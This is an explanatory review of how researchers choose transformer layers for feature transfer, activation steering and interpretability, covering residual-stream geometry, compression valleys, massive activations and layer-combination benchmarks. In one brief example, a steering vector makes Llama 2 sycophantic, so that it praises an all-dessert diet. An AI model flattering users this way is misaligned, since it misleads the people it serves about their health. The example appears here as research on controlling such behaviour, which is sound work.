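# Choosing a layer in large models for transfer, steering and explanation

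## What a layer is and three ways to use one

A large language model takes in text and gives back a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. In between, the input passes through a stack of blocks called layers. In the transformer, the design behind most current models, each layer has an attention step, which carries information from one token to another, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers, Llama-3.1-8B from Meta has 32, and GPT-3 has 96. State-space models such as Mamba are also stacks of blocks, but they use a recurrent state in place of attention.

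Text passes through a model's layers in order, and a researcher can copy or alter the numbers that any layer produces. Researchers do this to reuse what a trained model has learned on a new task (transfer), to change how the model behaves (steering), or to explain what it represents. All three uses require choosing a layer, and the architecture gives very little indication of which one to choose.

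### The residual stream

Each token has a running vector, a list of numbers, which every layer takes as input and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this vector as the residual stream: the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, writes the update as

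$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{block}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector (its embedding), $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and $\text{block}_\ell$ is what that layer computes. The formula leaves out that attention also draws on the vectors of other tokens. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The resulting scores, called logits, give the probabilities of the next token.

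Vectors must have the same width to be added, so the stream has the same number of entries at every depth (2,304 in Gemma-2-2B). This makes choosing a layer a problem, because a classifier or an added vector that fits layer 3 also fits layer 23, and the code will run without an error at either.

Layers of the same width can still represent information differently. In *interpreting GPT*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) pointed out that a model could rotate its input in some arbitrary way at every layer and still produce exactly the same outputs. It would keep the information, but the 500th entry would stand for something different at each depth. Trained models mostly avoid this, because a layer that adds to its input tends to leave the rest in place. But they do still drift, and the same feature may take a different form at different layers. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) call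 this "representational drift" in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. A direction found at layer 10 may therefore mean little at layer 25.

The vectors also get longer. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) gives growth factors of 4.3 for GPT-2 small, 1.5 for Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 for Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers it analyses. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) describes growth of several orders of magnitude in many models, measured from the input embeddings to the final layers. Length matters when adding a vector because the same update can turn a short stream vector much further than a long one, as *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains. For example, an update of length 1 at right angles to the stream turns a stream vector of length 2 by about 27 degrees, but one of length 20 by only about 3 degrees. A study that compares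 layers without accounting for length can therefore end up comparing steering strengths instead. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by making the added vector's length a fixed share of the stream vector's current length, 12 percent in its main experiments.

A vector added at layer 10 changes the input to every later layer. Those layers are nonlinear and their outputs change too, so the final sum doesn't change by just the added vector. In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt argues from this that the additive design doesn't guarantee that any method of reading or steering will work, and that each method has to be judged by its own results.

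To compare models of different sizes, researchers use relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the total number of layers. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) discusses layers 33 and 50 of Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, so their relative depths are about 41 percent and 62.5 percent. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) steers four neighbouring layers in models with 28 and 36 layers but eight in a model with 64, so that the steered group covers a similar share of the depth in each model.

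### What people do at a layer

In transfer, the model is frozen, so its weights don't change. A researcher runs texts through it and uses the activations at one layer as features for a new task. An activation is the vector at a given layer and token. Each text yields one vector per token at that layer, so the researcher usually averages them or keeps only the last.

A common way to use such features is a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each entry of the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Wang and colleagues, for example, train probes on a single layer's activations to tell anger, calm, fear, joy and sadness apart. The best layer for transfer is the one that gives the highest score on new examples of the task. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) measure this in *Layer by Layer* by scoring text features from every layer of several models on 32 tasks, including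 classification and clustering.

Changing a model can mean changing its weights. Full fine-tuning continues the training on new examples and updates everything. LoRA, which Hu and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021), leaves the original weights frozen and trains small additions to them. Where a weight matrix $W$ used to turn an input $x$ into $Wx$, the adapted model computes

$$y = Wx + BAx$$

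If $W$ has $k$ rows and $d$ columns, then $A$ is $r \times d$ and $B$ is $k \times r$, with $r$ much smaller than $k$ or $d$. With $k = d = 4{,}096$ and $r = 8$, $W$ holds 16.8 million numbers, while $A$ and $B$ together hold 65,536, about 0.4 percent as many. $B$ usually starts at zero, as *BaLoRA* (2026) explains, so training begins from the unchanged model. Someone who wants a model to draft contracts could train these additions in all 32 layers or only in the last eight. The best choice gives the highest accuracy on the new task with the least loss of skill elsewhere.

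Steering leaves the weights alone and adds a vector to the activations while the model generates text. The usual recipe is mean-difference steering, and its standard form is contrastive activation addition (CAA), from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They take a multiple-choice question and make two copies, one ending in the answer letter that shows the behaviour and one ending in the other letter. From $N$ such pairs they compute

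$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[a_\ell(x_i^+) - a_\ell(x_i^-)\right]$$

where $a_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ on the answer letter, $x_i^+$ the copy that shows the behaviour and $x_i^-$ the copy that does not. The two copies share everything except that letter, so the subtraction cancels most of what has to do with the topic or the wording. During generation they add $\alpha v_\ell$ to the stream at every token after the prompt. The multiplier $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the other way.

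The opening example concerns sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. When a user suggests eating only dessert for all meals, Llama 2 7B calls this a great idea if the vector is added at layer 13, but politely declines to recommend the diet if the vector is subtracted.

The best layer is harder to define for steering than for transfer. The layer where a vector shifts behaviour most could also be the one where it ruins the text, so a fair comparison has to report the damage as well as the effect. Panickssery and colleagues check for damage with MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, and measure the effect as the probability that the model gives to the answer matching the behaviour. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) measure the effect differently in *Where to Steer*. They steer at seven strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, record how strongly the model prefers the matching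 answer at each one, and use the slope of the best-fit line. A layer that does very well at one strength but erratically at the others could therefore rank high on the first measure and low on the second.

Researchers also use probes to explain models. High probe accuracy at a layer shows that a linear classifier can find the information there, but not that the model uses it. Belrose and colleagues warn that probes can rely on features unrelated to the model's own performance.

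The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own output matrix to an intermediate activation, as if the remaining layers added nothing:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)$$

The logit lens takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer and applies LayerNorm, the model's final normalisation step, followed by its output matrix. The result shows which next token the model would predict from that layer. In nostalgebraist's example, GPT-2 processes the words "We train GPT-3, an aut", and an intermediate layer predicts the ending "oreceptor" before later layers predict "oregressive". The lens can be misleading because representations drift between layers, so Belrose and colleagues train a correction for each layer, called the tuned lens.

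A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained on one layer's activations. It turns each activation into a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction for each active feature. One feature might be active only where the text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge.

For explanation, the best layer is one whose description is both faithful and useful. Belrose and colleagues test faithfulness by removing a direction that the tuned lens depends on and checking whether the model's output also changes. Usefulness depends on the description's purpose, such as spotting a prompt that carries a hidden attack. A perfectly faithful description of layer 2 might show only that the current word is a plural noun, which is of little use to someone investigating deception.

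### The cost of trying every layer

The obvious way to choose a layer is to run the same test at every layer and compare the results, which is called a layer sweep. Panickssery and colleagues build a vector at each layer, add it with multipliers of −1 and 1, and measure the effect on 50 held-out questions. For seven behaviours and the 32 layers of the smaller Llama 2 model, that comes to 22,400 answers. This is practical when an answer is a single letter, but less practical when each trial requires generating long replies and grading them with another model.

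In fine-tuning, testing each layer requires a training run. With sparse autoencoders, trying a new layer may mean training a new autoencoder, so people often use layers for which someone else has already trained one. For Gemma-2-27B, *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* could choose only from layers 10, 22 and 34. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) probes every layer first, then trains autoencoders only at the candidate layers.

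The oracle layer is the layer that scores best in an exhaustive sweep, and researchers use it to judge selection methods that need less compute. Its score can be slightly inflated, because with 32 layers and a small test set, the best layer wins partly through luck. A careful sweep therefore picks the layer on one set of examples and reports its score on another. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) includes a check of this kind.

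A sweep for one layer out of 32 needs 32 trials. Steering at several layers at once is another matter. The number of ways to choose $K$ layers out of $L$ is $\binom{L}{K}$, and for three out of 32 that gives

$$\binom{32}{3} = \frac{32 \times 31 \times 30}{3 \times 2 \times 1} = 4{,}960$$

A 64-layer model has 41,664 possible sets of three layers, so testing them all takes that many trials for each steering strength. In a 32-layer model, adding one layer at a time and keeping the best at each step cuts the number of trials from 4,960 to 93, but it can miss three layers that work well only together.

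*TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) calls the full search impractical, and methods for predicting the layer exist mainly to avoid it. Some score each layer from the activations used to build the steering vector, or from the logit lens, without steering the model. Others run one sweep on training examples and learn from it to predict a layer for each new input. Either kind has to do better than using a random layer or the middle one, since those choices need no computation.

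### Where researchers disagree

Some researchers think the middle layers are generally the right choice. Skean and colleagues argue that intermediate layers have removed low-level noise, while the last layer can become too specialised in the model's training task. Billa does not share this view but describes the middle layer as the standard choice in steering.

Wang and colleagues argue that the best layer depends on the operation, because reading a concept from the residual stream and changing it there are different tasks. Billa argues that the concept matters most, and that a mean-difference vector should work only at layers where the model's own output matrix already detects the concept. Gadgil and colleagues argue that the best layer can depend on the individual input. They suggest that positive sentiment may rest on the acting when a model rates a film and on the flavour of the food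 when it rates a restaurant. If the model represents acting and flavour at different depths, one fixed layer cannot suit both prompts.

The last position is that the choice of layer often matters little. Each layer adds to the residual stream and preserves part of what came before, so several layers may hold much the same information. *BLADE* (2026), which reads activations to decide when a model has reasoned long enough, suggests this may be why quite different sets of layers could work equally well. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* also supports this position for probes outside the earliest layers. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) attributes some of the dependence on layer to the method, since two techniques built on the same autoencoder features can differ in how sensitive they are to it. This position is easier to defend for reading activations than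 for steering, where Nguyen and colleagues warn that a badly chosen layer can be worse than no steering.

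## How representations change from the first layer to the last

The choice of layer matters because activations change a great deal with depth, often in similar ways across models. The cause of these changes is harder to identify, and the best-known pattern comes largely from a single token.

### Measuring a layer

Skean and colleagues base much of their analysis on matrix-based entropy, which describes how evenly a set of vectors spreads over different directions. Put $N$ vectors in the rows of a matrix $Z$. The Gram matrix $K = ZZ^\top$ holds the dot product of every pair of rows. Each of its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ is the amount of squared length that the vectors have along one of several perpendicular directions. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives shares $p_i$ that add up to 1, and the entropy of order $\alpha$ is

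$$S_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}, \qquad S_1(Z) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Skean and colleagues mostly use the second formula, which is the limit as $\alpha$ approaches 1. Raising $e$ to the power $S_1$ turns the entropy into an effective number of directions. Four equal eigenvalues have shares of 0.25 each and give 4. Shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.2, because nearly everything lies along one direction. Effective rank is a similar measure that uses the square roots of the eigenvalues, again divided by their sum. This gives the small directions more weight, so the second example has an effective rank of about 2.2.

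For prompt entropy, the rows of $Z$ are the token vectors of a single prompt. For dataset entropy, each row is the average of one prompt's token vectors, so the measure compares whole prompts. High or low entropy of either kind isn't good or bad in itself, since a layer that gave every token a random vector would have very high prompt entropy and be useless.

Curvature treats a prompt as a path from token to token and averages the angle between each step and the next. If $z_k$ is the vector of token $k$ and $s_k = z_{k+1} - z_k$ is the step that follows it, the angle $\theta_k$ between two neighbouring steps is given by

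$$\cos\theta_k = \frac{s_k \cdot s_{k+1}}{\|s_k\|\,\|s_{k+1}\|}$$

A prompt of $L$ tokens has $L-2$ of these angles, and its curvature is their average.

The remaining measures test invariance, meaning whether a layer gives similar vectors to damaged copies of the same text. Skean and colleagues split words and add random typing errors, so "The quick brown fox" might become "The qTuXi bro wn fox". They average each copy's token vectors and compare the results using InfoNCE, LiDAR and DiME. InfoNCE and DiME use two copies of each prompt. LiDAR needs more, and *Does Representation Matter?* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2024) uses 16.

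| Measure | High value | Low value |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt entropy | Tokens spread over many directions | A few directions dominate |
| Dataset entropy | Prompts differ in many directions | Prompts look alike |
| Curvature | Sharp turns from token to token | A smooth path |
| InfoNCE (a loss) | A copy is hard to match with its partner | Copies of one prompt lie close together |
| LiDAR | Copies form tight, separate clusters | Clusters are loose or overlap |
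| DiME | True pairs are much more alike than random pairs | True pairs hardly stand out |

### What the theorems prove

Skean and colleagues give three theorems that connect these measures. According to the first, effective rank is never larger than the effective number of directions, $e^{S_1}$. With the usual definition of effective rank, it is never smaller. In the lopsided example, effective rank is 2.2 and $e^{S_1}$ is 1.2. The two quantities still tend to fall together when one direction dominates, so the measured profiles don't depend on which is larger.

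The second theorem relates the spread of tokens within each prompt to dataset entropy. Dataset entropy grows roughly as $\log(D^2/N)$ if the tokens in every prompt spread out as widely as possible, but only as $\log(D^2/N^3)$ if each prompt's tokens all point the same way, where $D$ is the width of the vectors and $N$ the number of prompts. The proof assumes random Gaussian inputs and a model that treats all directions alike, conditions far from those of real text. The preprint's proof also omits the division by the sum of the eigenvalues. Restoring it removes the contrast, because in each case the prompt averages are equally long and nearly at right angles, which gives an entropy of about $\log N$.

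The third theorem, which is better supported, shows that $\log N$ minus the InfoNCE loss can't exceed the information that the vectors carry about their inputs, which can't exceed the entropy of the vectors. So if damaged copies of prompts are easy to recognise from a layer's vectors, those vectors must vary enough to tell many prompts apart.

None of the theorems involves a task, so none can prove which layer will be best for one. A layer could keep plenty of information about typing style and very little about sentiment. Skean and colleagues even find some of the best features in layers with low prompt entropy, which the second theorem, taken literally, would suggest avoiding.

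### The dip in the middle

In Pythia-410M, a small open model trained to predict the next token, prompt entropy drops sharply in the middle layers and recovers in the later layers. Researchers call this dip a compression valley. Among Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, larger models have deeper valleys. During training, the middle layers change most, while the earliest layers settle quickly.

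In BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions and was trained to fill in hidden words, entropy stays high across all layers, with only mild compression. Entropy varies less across layers in Mamba, a state-space model, than in Pythia.

Image models show a similar contrast. AIM, which learned to predict the next patch of an image, compresses its representations most in the middle layers, where its features are also most accurate. Four image models trained in other ways (ViT, BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE) become more accurate towards the last layers. Skean and colleagues conclude that autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each piece from the ones before it, causes the compression. But this conclusion rests on one autoregressive image model, and Mamba, which also learned by predicting the next token, is a counterexample, so autoregressive training can't be sufficient on its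 own.

The entropy valley also depends on the text and on later training. Repeating tokens in a prompt lowers entropy in the middle layers, while inserting random tokens raises it mostly in the first few. Qwen 2.5-Math, which was trained further on mathematics and step-by-step reasoning, keeps higher entropy than the ordinary Qwen 2.5. Skean and colleagues found that prompts from a set of medical conversations fell into two separate groups in the middle layers of transformers, one with high entropy and one with low. Prompt length, complexity and overlap with the training data did not explain the split.

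Some models do not compress their representations in the middle layers. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) counts how many principal components are needed to capture 90 percent of the variance at each layer of models that make predictions from tables of data. The count rises early, stays high through the middle and falls near the output.

### One very long vector

Many language models place a special token at the start of every text. In the middle layers, its vector can become thousands of times longer than the others, which researchers call a massive activation. Attention heads in the same layers often give most of their weight to this first token, even though it carries almost no meaning, a pattern known as an attention sink.

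Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, show that the long vector is enough to produce the valley. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The largest share $p_1$ then satisfies

$$p_1 \geq \frac{M + aR}{M + R}$$

where $a$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other tokens line up with the first. Even if they don't line up at all, a prompt of 1,000 tokens whose first vector is 1,000 times as long as each of the others has $M$ about 1,000 times as large as $R$. More than 99.9 percent of the squared length then lies along one direction. The entropy is close to zero, however varied the other 999 tokens are.

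They also tested the cause by removing what the first layer's feed-forward network adds to the first token in LLaMA3 8B, leaving the other tokens' updates alone. Entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to its usual 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, the long vector forms in several stages, and the valley vanished only when they blocked every stage.

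An enormous vector already in the residual stream explains an earlier result from Skean and colleagues, because adding a moderate update to such a vector leaves it enormous. They measured entropy inside each layer and found that it drops mainly after the layer's output is added to the stream. Before that, the outputs of attention and the feed-forward network are only mildly compressed.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the sudden appearance of the long vector to a single layer, after which the vector's direction stays stable. In Pythia 410M, the vector appears at layer 5 regardless of the prompt, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found similar curves for code, web prose and mathematics. In Gemma 7B, all the vectors start long, and the model produces the same imbalance by shrinking every one except the first.

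Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use these results to divide the stack into three phases. In roughly the first 20 percent of layers, tokens exchange information freely. From there to about 85 percent, sinks limit the exchange and entropy is low. In the remaining layers, the other tokens' vectors catch up in length, and attention shifts to specific positions such as the previous token. The boundaries vary, and in some models the first phase is a single layer. The work covers only transformers that process text from left to right. In some of them, the sinks persist even after the compression is gone.

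### A peak in dimension

Other researchers find that intrinsic dimension peaks at the depths where prompt entropy dips. Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent ways in which nearby points can vary, and they estimate it from the distances between neighbours. To include twice as many neighbours, the radius around a point must grow by a factor of 2 if the points lie on a line, 1.41 if they lie on a flat sheet and only 1.07 if they fill ten dimensions.

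Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, applied this to five models with 32 layers each, using thousands of 20-token passages. The measured dimension was in the tens, although the vectors have 4,096 entries. In four of the models, it rose at about layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen by layer 20. In OPT-6.7B, the peak ran from about layer 17 to 23. Shuffling the words removed most of the peak, and untrained models had none.

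A valley in one measure is compatible with a peak in the other because the measures use different vectors. Prompt entropy compares the vectors of all the tokens in one prompt, including the first token's, which is very long. Cheng and colleagues compare only the last token's vector across passages, so the length of the first token's vector does not enter their calculation directly.

They also trained small classifiers at each layer to find out what information the layers at the peak encode. In these layers, the classifiers became worse at recovering a sentence's length or the words in it, and better at detecting swapped words or an implausible order of events. Accuracy on grammar and meaning usually reached its maximum during the peak and stayed close to it afterwards. Models whose peak started earlier also predicted text better (a rank correlation of 0.65), but this is weak evidence because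 there were only five models.

The middle-layer peak in intrinsic dimension replicates well. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports maximum dimensions of about 19 to 22 in six smaller models. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) also finds the middle peak, with a second one near the end in OLMo, Pythia and Qwen.

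It is less clear what the estimated dimension means. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, prove that true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next if each layer stretches distances by no more than some fixed factor, as nearly all standard layers do. Such a layer can bend or crumple a sheet of paper but cannot turn it into a solid block. For text, the strict definition is of little use because there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, and a finite set of points has dimension zero at every layer. The peak is therefore a real change in the distances between neighbouring points, but it doesn't count the true degrees of freedom.

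The measured dimension also depends on the choice of text. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) found that nouns seem to have a much higher dimension than prepositions in Qwen3-8B, but prepositions came out higher when they used 25 different words of each kind, with 400 examples per word. A point's neighbours are mostly the same word in other contexts when the sample has few distinct words, but are other words when it has many, so the estimate measures different things in the two cases. The switch begins when the number of distinct words reaches the number of samples divided by the number of neighbours. Near that point, dimension climbs towards the last layers, so the same model can show a different depth profile on a different word list.

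### Why the layers differ

One explanation is that late layers specialise in predicting the next token and lose some of what other tasks need. Some evidence from brain scans supports this. Antonello and Cheng, in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024), predicted people's brain activity from each layer and found that accuracy closely followed intrinsic dimension (correlation 0.85). After the peak, the layers shifted towards predicting the next token. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) puts the best match just after the last high-dimensional phase instead. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 25 fMRI studies, also favours intermediate layers, although the comparison is qualitative.

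Specialisation could explain why the last layer is worse than the ones before it, but not why there is a valley in the middle layers. A clean test of the training objective's effect would train the same architecture on the same data with different objectives. Comparing BERT with Pythia, or AIM with DINOv2, can't isolate that effect because the models in each pair differ in too many other ways.

Skean and colleagues prefer a different explanation, in which middle layers discard surface noise and keep meaning. The classifiers of Cheng and colleagues fit this well, but the invariance measures fit it badly. In Pythia, LiDAR is lowest in the middle layers, and both LiDAR and DiME fall there during training. By the definitions of these measures, the middle layers become worse at grouping damaged copies of a prompt. The first token could be responsible here too, because if its huge vector enters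 every average, all prompts will look alike.

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) separate wording from meaning more directly in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*. They take a sentence such as "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building", a paraphrase with different wording, and a near copy in which the motorcycle is outside. A layer passes if its representations of the sentence and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to its representation of the near copy. Performance often dips in the middle layers and becomes more reliable only in later ones. Token identity is hardest to recover at about 40 to 60 percent of the depth, but scores on many tests of meaning are also weak there, so these layers lose surface detail without capturing meaning better.

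This conflicts with Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, who find that the compressed layers give the best features for classification and suggest that compression makes such tasks easier. Yet the first token's long vector is nearly the same for every input, so its effect on entropy is weak evidence about whether the other tokens contain less noise. Rizwan and colleagues found a similar dip in a model whose entropy stays roughly level, so the dip can occur without a drop in entropy. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) places the best features of a DNA sequence model at layer 10, just before massive activations compress layer 11.

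Recomputing every measure without the first token would show how much of the compression valley is an artefact of that token. If the valley disappears but the middle layers still give the best features, compression can't be the reason they do. Blocking the massive activation and retesting the features would help show whether they depend on it. An unchanged score would suggest that they don't, but a lower score would be hard to interpret, because blocking the activation also removes the attention sinks and so changes the input to every later layer.

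## Reusing frozen features from different layers

Research on which layers transfer began with image networks. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski et al., 2014) copied layers from one trained network into another and found that early layers suited many tasks, while later ones were more specific to the original task. With large language models, researchers usually freeze the whole model and compare layers by using each one's activations as features for a classifier. A layer before the last usually scores best, but often by only a few points, and changing the classifier can affect the score more than changing the layer.

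### The embedding benchmark

The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) is a public set of tests for embeddings, which are vectors that each represent a whole text. Skean and colleagues chose 32 English tasks from it. Ten are classification tasks, such as sorting bank customers' questions by topic, and six are clustering tasks, which group similar texts. Nine compare the similarity of two sentence vectors with human ratings, four rank texts by relevance, and three test whether two texts match. In the classification tasks, a simple classifier learns from one layer's vectors. The similarity and ranking tasks need no training because the score depends only on how close the vectors are.

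They tested every layer of models from five families: Pythia, Llama 3, Mamba, BERT and LLM2Vec. LLM2Vec turns a language model into an embedding model by letting each token attend to later tokens and then training it further. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gain ranged from 2 to 16 percent, and the best layer was often near the middle. The scores of individual layers appear only as curves, but Skean and colleagues gave averages for three models in their 2024 paper, *Does Representation Matter?*:

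| Model | Last layer | Best layer | Tasks where another layer beat the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM2Vec 8B | 64.7% | 66.8% | 100% |
| Pythia 410M | 49.8% | 53.3% | 96.6% |
| Mamba 130M | 46.9% | 50.9% | 100% |

The percentages in the right-hand column are weak evidence. If the scores of Pythia 410M's 24 layers differed only by chance, some other layer would still outscore the last one in about 96 percent of tasks. The average gains of 2.1 to 4.0 points are better evidence, although picking a layer by its test score inflates them somewhat.

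LLM2Vec still scores 2.1 points higher with an earlier layer, so training a model for embeddings doesn't necessarily make its last layer the best. Skean and colleagues also compared Llama 3 8B with two LLM2Vec versions of it. Both versions produced more similar vectors for damaged copies of the same text than the original did. Prompt entropy rose in the version trained without labels and fell in the one that also had supervised training, so neither a rise nor a fall reliably indicates a better embedding model.

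### Newer models and smaller gaps

The advantage of the middle layers is smaller in a more recent test. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, tested nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They trained linear classifiers for 24 MTEB tasks covering 31 languages. Using the residual stream at 60 percent depth instead of the last layer changed a model's average accuracy by −1.1 to +1.3 points, an average gain of about half a point.

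They averaged only the vectors of ordinary text tokens, leaving out special tokens such as the one at the start. The very long first vector that produces the compression valley therefore couldn't dominate their averages. This may partly explain why they found a smaller gap than Skean and colleagues, but the models and tasks also differ.

Odonnat and colleagues found larger gains by taking features from inside a layer. They compared eight places in each one, including the outputs of attention, the feed-forward network and the normalisation steps. For a place $m$ in layer $\ell$, they define the gain as

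$$g(\ell, m) = \text{acc}(\ell, m) - \text{acc}(\text{last layer}, \text{residual stream})$$

In language models, the best features usually came from the second normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream just before the feed-forward network uses it. At 60 percent depth, these features beat the last layer's residual stream by 2.0 to 3.5 points in all nine models. This may be because normalisation makes the token vectors more equal in length, so a few long ones can't dominate the average.

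The best combination of layer and place within it gained between 2.0 and 4.1 points. Always using the second normalisation step at 60 percent depth recovered 86 percent of that gain on average, while the best layer of the residual stream recovered only 39 percent. But Odonnat and colleagues chose this rule after seeing results for the same models and tasks, so it may do worse on a new model. Even among the models they tested, the best depth for these features was about 70 percent in Qwen3 but close to 50 percent in Llama 3 and Gemma 3.

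In other studies, the best layer is close to the end. Rizwan and colleagues find that MTEB scores usually peak in the last few layers, though not always in the final one. A suitable prompt can also make late layers more useful. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) points out that next-token prediction does not train a model to summarise a sentence in its last token's vector. The PromptEOL method therefore asks what the sentence "means in one word" and takes the vector at the end of the prompt, where the model would predict the summary as the next token. *ReverseEOL* (2026) tests such prompts on three models with about 7 billion parameters and finds that the last layer is never the best, but the second-to-last is the best or very close to it.

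In some embedding models, the last layer clearly works best. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) tests models that search documents by comparing individual token vectors. jina-embeddings-v4 scores 89.40 with its final layer, more than 2.5 points higher than with any earlier layer. In Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B, the score varies by less than 0.8 points from layer 4 to layer 28, the last. The variation is small partly because the test always keeps a single pooled vector from the final layer and changes only the layer that supplies the token vectors.

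The choice of model can also matter more than the choice of layer. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) uses frozen text features to guide an image generator. Layer 15 of Mistral-7B works better than its last layer, but the last layer of T5, an older text model, works better than every Mistral layer tested.

### How pooling moves the best layer

Researchers can get one vector per text by averaging the token vectors (mean pooling), keeping the last one, or using a special summary token called CLS, which models like BERT place at the start. In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models, most of them small, on 13 datasets and found that this choice can move the best layer from early in a model to late. The best layer was in the first third of the model in 61.1 percent of runs with mean pooling, and in the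 last third in 66.8 percent of runs with CLS.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because they used mean pooling only for classification but CLS for every kind of task. The difference is still large for classification alone, where the best layer was in the first third in 61 percent of runs with mean pooling and 23 percent with CLS or the last token.

In early layers, each token's vector is still close to the word itself, and averaging these vectors (mean pooling) can be enough to tell sports news from business news. The CLS token starts with no information about the text and gains it only through attention, over several layers. For embedding models built on T5, the median best layer on classification tasks was at 8 percent depth with mean pooling and 83 percent with the last token. A researcher who tried only one pooling method could therefore recommend layers at the wrong end of the model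 for the other.

The best layer's position also doesn't show how much that layer helps. Batra and colleagues tested four small left-to-right models on multiple-choice questions, with CLS listed as the pooling method in 24 runs. Fewer than half of those runs had their best layer in the first third of the model, but all of them had a layer there that scored within one point of the best. If CLS means the first token here, as it does in BERT, we would expect scores to vary little between layers, because the first token of a left-to-right model can't attend to the question that follows and its vector would be almost useless at every layer.

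### Combining layers

A researcher doesn't have to pick just one layer. Ulanovski, Blyachman and Bechler-Speicher (2026), in *Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry*, average the token vectors at each layer of a frozen model and combine the results with a graph neural network. Each layer's average becomes a node in a graph, and connected nodes exchange information. If $h_v$ is the current vector of node $v$ and $\mathcal{N}(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, one round computes

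$$m_v = \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} M(h_v, h_u), \qquad h_v^{\text{new}} = U(h_v, m_v)$$

The functions $M$ and $U$ are small networks trained on the task's examples. After one or two rounds, the method averages or sums the node vectors and passes the result to a classifier.

In the simpler version, every layer connects to every other. The other version, Cayley-Encoder, gives each node only four neighbours, arranged so that information can still cross the graph in a few steps. It builds the graph from 2 × 2 matrices of whole numbers modulo $n$, which fixes the number of nodes at

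$$|V_n| = n^3 \prod_{\text{prime } p \mid n}\left(1 - \frac{1}{p^2}\right)$$

Gemma-2-2B provides 27 vectors, one from the starting embeddings and 26 from its layers. Setting $n = 3$ gives only 24 nodes, so the method uses $n = 4$, which gives 48. The 21 spare nodes start as zeros and only pass information along.

Ulanovski and colleagues tested four models on five classification tasks. The averages over all 20 combinations show how much each part of the method contributes:

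| Features and classifier | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Last layer, simple classifier | 55.2% |
| Learned weighted sum of all layers | 56.0% |
| Best single layer, simple classifier | 62.7% |
| Last layer, small neural network | 79.8% |
| Layers combined without exchanging information (Deepset) | 82.1% |
| Fully connected graph | 87.7% |
| Cayley-Encoder | 87.9% |

Ulanovski and colleagues emphasise average gains of 33 points over the last layer and 25 over the best single layer. But training a small neural network on the last layer alone provides about 25 of the 33 points. Choosing the best layer and keeping the simple classifier gains only 7.5 points.

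Cayley-Encoder's remaining advantage of about 8 points may come from combining layers or from having access to better ones. Training the same small network on each layer separately would help distinguish these explanations, but Ulanovski and colleagues trained it only on the last layer. They also ran each configuration only once.

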